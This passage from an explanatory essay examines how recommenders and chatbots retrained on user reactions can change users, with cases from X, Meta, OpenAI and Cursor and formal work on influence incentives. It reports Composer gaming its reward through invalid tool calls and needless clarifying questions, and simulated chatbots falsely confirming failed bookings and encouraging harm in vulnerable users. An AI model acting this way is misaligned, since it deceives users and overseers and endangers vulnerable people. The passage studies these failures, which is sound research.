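
Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a larger experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Those who switched were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations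 into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led newcomers to follow more conservative activists, and turning it off does not remove accounts that someone already follows. The newcomers' chronological feeds would therefore have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

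This may explain why an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no effect on political attitudes. If a recommender has changed people, the change can last after the recommender is switched off, so a test that switches it off can miss the change. A finding of no effect in such a test is therefore weak grounds for clearing a company of blame.

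The X experiment measured changes in users over several weeks, and those changes could plausibly last through the lists of accounts users follow. But no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The researchers inferred that the effects persist by comparing two different groups, and the quarter of users who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently for reasons the researchers could not observe. The experiment also didn't examine whether X retrained its algorithm on the changed behaviour.

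Feelings towards political opponents can also change, at least for a while. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment which found that moving hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds changed how they felt about the other party. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, a researcher warned against generalising the size of that effect, because the experiment took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 election and measured only short-term changes.

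### A reminder to sleep that kept people watching

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the field experiment that comes closest to a full cycle of retraining. To reduce late-night viewing, a large short-video platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. It did this between 1 and 5 in the morning for a week, for a randomly chosen group of users but not for a control group.

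Late-night use in the chosen group rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended, and the platform continued to recommend more celebrity videos to these users.

Luo and colleagues explain this as the discovery of an existing taste, not a change in taste. On their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, so it seldom showed them any and, like the bank with group B, collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, as exploratory loans would for the bank. People watched the extra videos, and the recommender updated its estimates.

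The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra viewing. The evidence that retraining prolonged it is less direct. Seeing celebrities every night for a week might also have led people to like them more or to get used to staying up, and the recommender would then have supplied more such videos. Luo and colleagues point to further patterns in the platform's logs, including differences between users who had seen many such videos before and those who had seen few. A cleaner test would stop the recommender from learning for half the users in the campaign. If their extra viewing ended with the campaign while the others' continued, retraining would be the cause of the continued viewing.

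Whichever explanation is right, the platform tried to reduce late-night viewing but increased it. A review that ended on the last day of the campaign would not have included the weeks that followed.

### When publishers adapt to the ranking

A feed can also change the content available to recommend. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its news feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* used internal company documents to describe the outcome in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. The new ranking gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, so posts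 that started arguments scored well.

Hagey and Horwitz report that Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest, which encouraged publishers to produce more of them. Facebook's data scientists warned in internal memos that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it did well under the new ranking. A company spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media.

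That reply may be true, but it addresses a broader accusation than the one in the memos, which concerned how publishers responded to the ranking. The memos and Peretti's complaint are good evidence that people inside and outside the company noticed the publishers' response at the time. They do not show how much angrier the ranking made posts, and no experiment has measured this.

Publishers may change what they write to suit a ranking algorithm even if readers' tastes stay the same. The usual experiment, in which a platform randomly gives some readers an algorithmic feed and others a chronological one, can't reveal this change because both groups read posts by publishers who have adapted to the algorithm. Milli and colleagues note that the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram had this limitation. A platform could get closer to measuring the change by altering the ranking for a whole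 country or language at once and comparing what publishers produce there with what publishers produce elsewhere.

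## What happens when chatbots and coding agents learn from user reactions?

A chatbot writes its own replies, unlike a recommender, which can only rank what other people have made. Retraining a chatbot on users' reactions can therefore change the content itself as well as which content users see.

Companies build chatbots in stages. In pre-training, they train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Rewards often come from paid raters, or from a second model trained on their judgements. They can also come from users, when they click a thumbs-up, send an annoyed follow-up message or keep a line of code the model wrote.

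Training a model on user reactions creates a feedback loop. The model's replies affect how people react and perhaps what they believe, the company converts the reactions into rewards, and the rewards shape the next version's replies. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term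 feedback and said that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company thought the ratings had probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

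Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the company adds the ratings with weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds 0.5. This can happen without any change in the users or in the main reward, which still favours the candid reply.

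Before the launch, OpenAI got good results from its offline tests and from an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their views. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

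An A/B test avoids the weakness of tests on historical data because real people react to the new model. This one still missed the problem, largely because it measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win. To catch this kind of problem, a test needs to measure something the reward leaves out.

The episode documents the link from users' reactions to the model's behaviour, but the evidence is OpenAI's own diagnosis of an update that changed several things at once. OpenAI reported no comparison of versions with and without the ratings. The case also does not show that earlier versions of ChatGPT had changed their users, since people may have liked flattery just as much before they ever used a chatbot.

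Researchers also dispute how much sycophancy comes from user preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every stage of training in fully open models and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting earlier evidence. One study found sycophancy in models that had only been through pre-training, but a later test did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. The same review cites Shapira and colleagues, who showed formally how training on a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data.

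These findings can all be true. Pre-training may create a tendency toward sycophancy that a later reward strengthens, and OpenAI had to explain only why one update was more sycophantic than the previous version, not where sycophancy first came from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also objects that blaming users' preferences distracts from developers' decisions. That objection holds even if OpenAI's diagnosis is right, because the company chose to reward the ratings and decided how much weight to give them.

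### Hearts for Meta AI

A randomised experiment at Meta measured the same link more carefully. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart emoji, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to a million examples to predict which replies would receive hearts, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

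| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

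The farewells explain little of the gain. If replies with "bye" earn two hearts per thousand instead of one, the extra farewells in the most heavily trained version would add about 20 hearts per million, out of an increase of 280. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A warmer tone would be harder to notice than the absurd repetition of "bye", because in a conversation about a failing relationship it would look like good service.

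The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, which users tend to dislike. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to correct for this, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both heart-trained versions. They write in their introduction that the 28 percent gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent fall in the helpfulness score.

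The company randomised users and changed only one weight, so the experiment is strong evidence that rewarding reactions alters a deployed chatbot and that the altered chatbot draws more of those reactions. The smaller gain is less certain, with a reported 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although the company assigned whole users to versions. The experiment covers one round of training and does not follow a further version trained on the hearts that users gave the cheerful version.

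### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has run the cycle many times over. It began with Tab, an autocomplete tool that handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, set out, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

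0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The trained model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor released a new version and collected the data for the next step every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. For the same number of requests, users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

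In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle, it collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and deploys it. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and delay fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

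Composer also learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which engineers call reward hacking. An agent acts by issuing tool calls, such as a command to open a file. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer wasn't penalized for failing a task if it made an invalid call. It began making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor's engineers fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as bad.

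The other hack was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score, so it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. The Tab formula creates a similar incentive, since an edit with a 10 percent chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15 and doing nothing earns zero. Making no suggestion is often right for autocomplete, but someone who asks an agent to fix a program wants it fixed. Because clarifying questions are sometimes useful, no single question would have revealed the problem. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

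Composer's case is the fullest record here of a repeating loop, since each version trains on reactions to its own behaviour or that of a very recent predecessor. The record covers changes in the model but not in programmers. Edits that programmers accept become part of the code Composer later works on, but the company reports no measurement of how this affects later versions.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument has some merit, because a programmer can run the code and has reasons to care about the result that don't depend on the reward. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*,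 an interview with Composer's research lead Federico Cassano, gives another reason to train on live use, because models sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and behave differently there.

But the company's own examples only weakly support the argument. Users who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but the training process discarded their reactions. According to the post, engineers caught the needless questions through monitoring, not through user complaints. The argument also depends on the assumption that the reward "truly captures what users want", which a reward hack puts in doubt.

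Learning from user reactions also assumes that users can quickly tell good work from bad. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit. If Composer fixes the fault a programmer asked about but leaves a security hole that nobody finds for six months, the edit stays in the code and the programmer sends no dissatisfied message. The edit is then a success by both published measures of user response. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, so that users will judge a complete outcome. This should help with faults that appear by the end of a task, but not with later ones.

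In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, points out that a failure in live training gives a real user a bad result, whereas a failed simulation wastes some computing time.

SpaceX took control of this loop when it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* announced a model trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of programmers working with agents. The editor became Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Users' reactions to one company's agent can therefore help train another model under a new owner.

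### Users who cannot tell

Simulations had already shown, before either company's account, that a chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to hide failures from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and retraining until the ratings stopped rising. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, the booking tool returned an error, and the user saw only the chatbot's message. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the chatbot often reported that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

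The researchers also simulated therapy-like conversations in which some users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged drug use, violence or theft. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the trained model picked them out from cues in their background and encouraged the harmful behavior, while it answered everyone else appropriately.

Such targeting is hard to see when few users are vulnerable, because it barely changes the average rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sensible advice earns a rating of 1 from ordinary users and 0 from the vulnerable 2 percent, while harmful encouragement earns the reverse. Sensible advice for everyone averages 0.98, encouragement for everyone averages 0.02, and encouragement for only the vulnerable, with sensible advice for the rest, averages 1.00. Training rewards the targeted version most, but a company would see only a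 0.02 rise over sensible advice and read it as a small improvement. In the actual experiment, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the targeting model and the original.

Safeguards had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to each round of training. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder for a judge to recognise as harmful.

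These results depend on simulated users that the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They call one of their four settings unrealistic, and they ran no experiments with real people, partly for ethical reasons. The experiments show that ordinary training can find and target an existing weakness, but they don't measure how many real users have one. The simulated users' tastes also stayed fixed, so the experiments don't test whether chatbots make people more vulnerable over time.

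Field data suggest that some users approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software that kept transcripts private to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a partner. Severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk.

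The researchers also found about 50 instances in which people appeared to adopt false beliefs that Claude had validated and then act on them, for instance by ending relationships. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. In about 50 others, people sent messages that Claude had drafted and often regretted it immediately, though a thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded a success.

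These results are a strong reason not to rely on users to expose every failure. They don't show that the risky replies caused the higher ratings, since people who discuss their relationships may rate more generously than people who want help with a spreadsheet. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any version of Claude. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

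An experiment with live chats comes closer to showing that a chatbot's replies can both change people and win their approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right in a conflict, by 1.06 points on the study's scale, and less willing to repair it, by 0.51 points. They also rated the replies 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more inclined to return. A company that trained on those ratings would strengthen the behaviour that had shifted people's judgement. However, the study measured stated intentions and did not retrain a chatbot on the ratings.

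Some users do notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussion of ChatGPT and finds that some people blame the training method, some suspect a business decision and others blame users themselves. Some stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating conversations, a growing share of the remaining ratings comes from people who like the flattery, much as speech assistants lose recordings from the speakers they serve badly.

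### More models that learn from use

A user's written follow-up can carry more information than a heart or a thumb, since it often explains what was wrong with an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for training a model on these follow-ups. The method compares the model's original reply with what it would have written had it already seen the follow-up, and moves the model towards the latter. On a collection of real conversations, this improved scores for alignment and for following instructions without reducing other abilities. Corrections are useful evidence when users notice a mistake, but a user who believes a false booking confirmation won't correct it.

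Other developers want to shorten the cycle or to draw more of their training from deployment. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that trains an agent on its work in deployment and loads each update into the running model, behind an ordinary chat interface. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, traces everything in its training runs back to its production environment or to feedback from real users. In its example, though, the feedback led to an update only through staff, who realised that the agent lacked tools for finding definitions in code, built them and then retrained the model.

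*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) tailors the reward to each user. It summarises the user's past conversations as a written persona and ranks possible replies by how well they suit that persona. This could stop a chatbot from giving everyone the style that the majority prefers. The persona would also supply the kind of background information that Williams and colleagues' model used to find the vulnerable 2 percent.

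## What should a system aim at when it can change what people want?

Training a system on clicks or ratings can create an influence incentive, a reward for changing people as well as serving them. A company that only wants better service can choose a training method that is unlikely to exploit this incentive, or define the system's aim so that changing people brings no reward.

### Incentives that stay hidden

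Krueger and colleagues examined the choice of training method. They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a model with enough data and capacity would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. Engineers routinely hide incentives. For example, they keep the answers to a test out of training because memorising them would raise the model's score. Similarly, a recommender that learns only from the current click has little chance to learn that a more uniform audience would be easier to predict next month.

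An engineer can accidentally reveal such an incentive to a model by changing the training method, even if the measure of performance stays the same. To detect this, the researchers built two tests so simple that a model would almost certainly exploit the incentive if its training revealed it.

In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error now and makes the next round easier. A model that keeps guessing this high fails the test, because it is making worse guesses to change its own task.

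The second test is a game in which an agent's reward depends on its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by a full point. The agent is trained to maximize only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the agent has given up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

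Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between overwrites, the learners often failed. Suppose the outer loop compares rewards in every tenth round of the game. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 in that round and one that always cooperates earns 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Each learner's own updates still depend only on the current round, but the outer loop favours learners whose earlier choices raised their later rewards.

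Some learners failed even when selection happened after every round. Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, failed the game in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop. An agent that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it attributes to its current choice a reward that came from the previous one. Q-learning failed only under starting conditions the researchers had arranged, and otherwise it always learned to defect.

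Companies also run outer loops, in which they choose among systems that are already trained. If a platform tries several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the most viewing after a month, it selects for effects on users over that month, even if engineers trained every version to predict single clicks.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top raised the user's interest in its topic, and the more the article interested the user, the more likely they were to return. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, with or without an outer loop that selected for accuracy. The outer loop raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more drift only among recommenders that were right more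 than 60 percent of the time. The researchers had built drift into the simulation, but they found that a routine change in training can increase it at the same level of measured performance.

Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve the next round, it has moved to another copy when that round begins, and a different learner gets the benefit. In the two tests, this reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training, although in one version with ten learners they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the news simulation, it had no significant effect on the drift under the outer loop. The researchers suggest that the copies diverged as their users changed, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. This is a serious weakness, because a remedy for self-induced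 drift has to work after users have started to change. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, but people on different versions of a real platform share posts and talk.

### A reward that depends on who is judging

A hidden incentive remains in place, and the next change of method may reveal it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore ask what the aim itself should be. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. At each step *t*, the system is in a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward. They add the person's cognitive state c_t, which includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. (They write it as θ, which here already stands for a model's parameters.)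 The action can change both states:

(s_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) drawn from T(· | s_t, c_t, a_t)

The reward function R_c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is now the value that the person would give to the action if they were in cognitive state *c*, which need not be their state at the time. The model can therefore represent both what someone thinks today about what a system might do to them next year and what they would think of it afterwards, but someone still has to decide which of these judgements counts.

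In the main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing it makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary views. With ordinary views, Bob rates the content at −100 and inaction at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates the content at 100 and inaction at −100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment:

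U = Σ R_{c_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Over one step, showing the content gives a total of −100, while inaction gives 10. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and over three they are 100 and 30. Influence therefore gives the higher total from the third step, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. This aim favours people who are easy to please, whereas the performative optimum can favour people who are easy to predict.

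A defender of the aim could reply that, if the ratings are right, Bob is better off as a contented conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes ratings can be added up over time, and that 100 points from Bob before the change are worth as much as 100 from Bob after it. Bob could try to prevent the change by rating the content at −1,000 beforehand, but his later self could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could go on like this indefinitely.

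They also construct a case in which the person prefers inaction in every cognitive state, yet the sum of ratings favours influence. Before any influence, the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, they rate inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Ten steps of inaction give a total of 50, while nine acts of influence followed by one of inaction give 185. Influence scores higher because it puts the person in a state where they rate everything higher. This seems to me the most damaging example for the aim, since it doesn't depend on disagreement between the person's earlier and later selves.

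### Looking one step ahead or many

A shorter planning horizon (the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards) would protect Bob, because influencing him yields a gain only from the third step. But Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that this remedy can fail in other cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates ordinary news 5 and clickbait 8. After one piece of clickbait, the reader loses trust and rates everything 2.

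A system that considers only the next step will choose clickbait, because it gives 8 and news gives 5. Over three steps, starting with clickbait gives 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, while three pieces of news give 15. The best plan is two pieces of news and then clickbait, which gives 18, because the loss of trust comes after the last step the system counts. If the system makes a new three-step plan every day, it keeps postponing the clickbait and shows only news.

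A longer horizon lets a system account for the delayed harm from clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it also gives the system time to influence people in slower ways and benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases with one irreversible change of mind and no randomness. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than under any plan that avoids it, a system that maximises the sum of momentary ratings will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. Lengthening the horizon to reduce clickbait could therefore reward a system for encouraging addiction. It is still an empirical question whether commercial recommenders discover such strategies.

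It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by how much viewing it predicted for the rest of the session, which also depends on later recommendations. The first model is trained on sessions under the old recommender. Once the company deploys a recommender based on that model, the next model is trained on sessions in which the later recommendations have improved too. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is a form of policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-run plan. If the predictions are accurate enough, choosing one video at a time eventually leads to the same plan as explicit long-term optimisation. They caution that the effect may be weaker on real platforms, which also filter and reorder recommendations and whose users change for other reasons.

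### Eight possible aims

No horizon removes every incentive to influence people, so Carroll and colleagues compare eight aims that differ in whose judgement counts. The table includes what a system with each aim would do to Bob if he started with ordinary views and the system had several steps in which to act.

| Aim | Whose judgement counts | Result for Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, judging that moment's action | Conspiracy content | Rewards moving people into states where they give higher ratings |
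| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Conspiracy content | Ignores all earlier objections, so it leaves influence almost unrestricted |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging everything that follows | Inaction | Locks in early preferences, and can still change people in ways they come to hate |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Inaction | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone, and can still influence them |
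| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the development of their judgement unchanged | Inaction | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next action | Inaction | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as a better-informed one | Depends on the choice | Requires someone to choose, and can still move people away from the chosen version |
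| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Inaction | May allow only inaction |

The final-reward aim fails Bob even over a single step, because one video turns him into someone who looks back on it and gives it 100. The usual way of training chatbots resembles this aim, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have affected their judgement. It also resembles the myopic aim, because training usually counts only the next reply. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, since the methods' designers did not have changing preferences in mind.

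Five of the eight aims leave Bob alone, but another example shows that three of those five are less safe than they look. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and rate it −10 at every step. The initial, natural-shift and myopic aims all have the assistant encourage him, because they use preferences under which he wants to write poetry. An aim based on someone's original preferences can therefore still lead a system to change that person and leave them worse off by their own later judgement.

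ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π (a rule for choosing actions) meets this condition if

EU_c(π) ≥ EU_c(inaction) for every cognitive state *c* that could come about

EU_c is the expected total reward as judged by the person in state *c*. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another, which economists call Pareto efficiency. Policies that influence the person can pass. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

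More often, the condition gives somebody a veto. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates it at 100. Under ParetoUD, the trainer doesn't nudge her, because she objects while tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, although most people would probably worry more about turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist than about nudging Diana to exercise. Any formula that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as whether the person's new state rests on false beliefs.

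These small, invented examples show that each aim can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the system has exact information about how each version of a person would judge every action, so better surveys or more data would not resolve the disagreement.

### How retraining can lock in a preference

Companies often train chatbots to score well on a reward model, which stands in for human raters. If the reward model has learned only from judgements made at the start of the relationship, this training follows the initial-reward aim. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

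Retraining the reward model may not solve the problem. Suppose a company first surveys Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The reward model gives conspiracy content a score of 100, so the system shows it to him. If Bob returns to his ordinary views for a while, the old reward model still scores the content at 100, so the system shows him more of it and draws him back. When the company surveys him again, he gives the same answers as before. The reward model is now stable under retraining, since it fits the preferences it helps to maintain. Bob's answers are sincere, and the company could easily take them as evidence that it is serving him well.

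A survey during one of Bob's lapses would break the cycle, because the new reward model would reward inaction. But the better the system is at drawing him back, the shorter his lapses are and the less likely a survey is to fall within one. Keeping the answers from before his first exposure would also help, if the company had collected them and was willing to give them some weight.

### What counts as doing nothing?

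Three of the eight aims (natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) require an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened had the system done nothing. Carroll and colleagues use the same baseline to define influence. In their definition, a policy influences a person if it changes the probability distribution of the cognitive states the person might pass through, compared with inaction. This includes accidental side effects.

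A feed has to show something, so it is not obvious what inaction means. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The 2022 simulation of recommenders used random items, which hardly any company would offer as a service. A chronological feed is more practical, but the experiment on X suggests that it may still reflect the algorithm's influence on which accounts people follow.

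The date from which change is measured also matters. Suppose a company releases a new version of its feed every month and allows each one to move a user's political views by at most two points on a 100-point scale, compared with switching the feed off for that month. If every version moves the user one point in the same direction, each stays within the limit, but after three years the user's views have moved by 36 points. Measuring from the original launch date would reveal the change, but the company would then have to know what the user would think after three years without the feed, in a world where friends and newspapers had not used it either, and nobody has observed that world.

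Dependence causes a further problem for ParetoUD. Only versions of the person that could still come about have a veto. If, after years of use, the person can no longer return to an earlier, independent self, the remaining versions may all rate switching the system off very badly, and almost anything the system does will count as an improvement. A company could avoid this by fixing the baseline and the list of selves before release, but it would have to predict many years of a person's life. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence where defining it is especially hard.

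### Removing the benefit of influence

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to change what people want without having to say which preferences are good. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs may be delicate, and so may the price of an asset, which may be illegal to manipulate.

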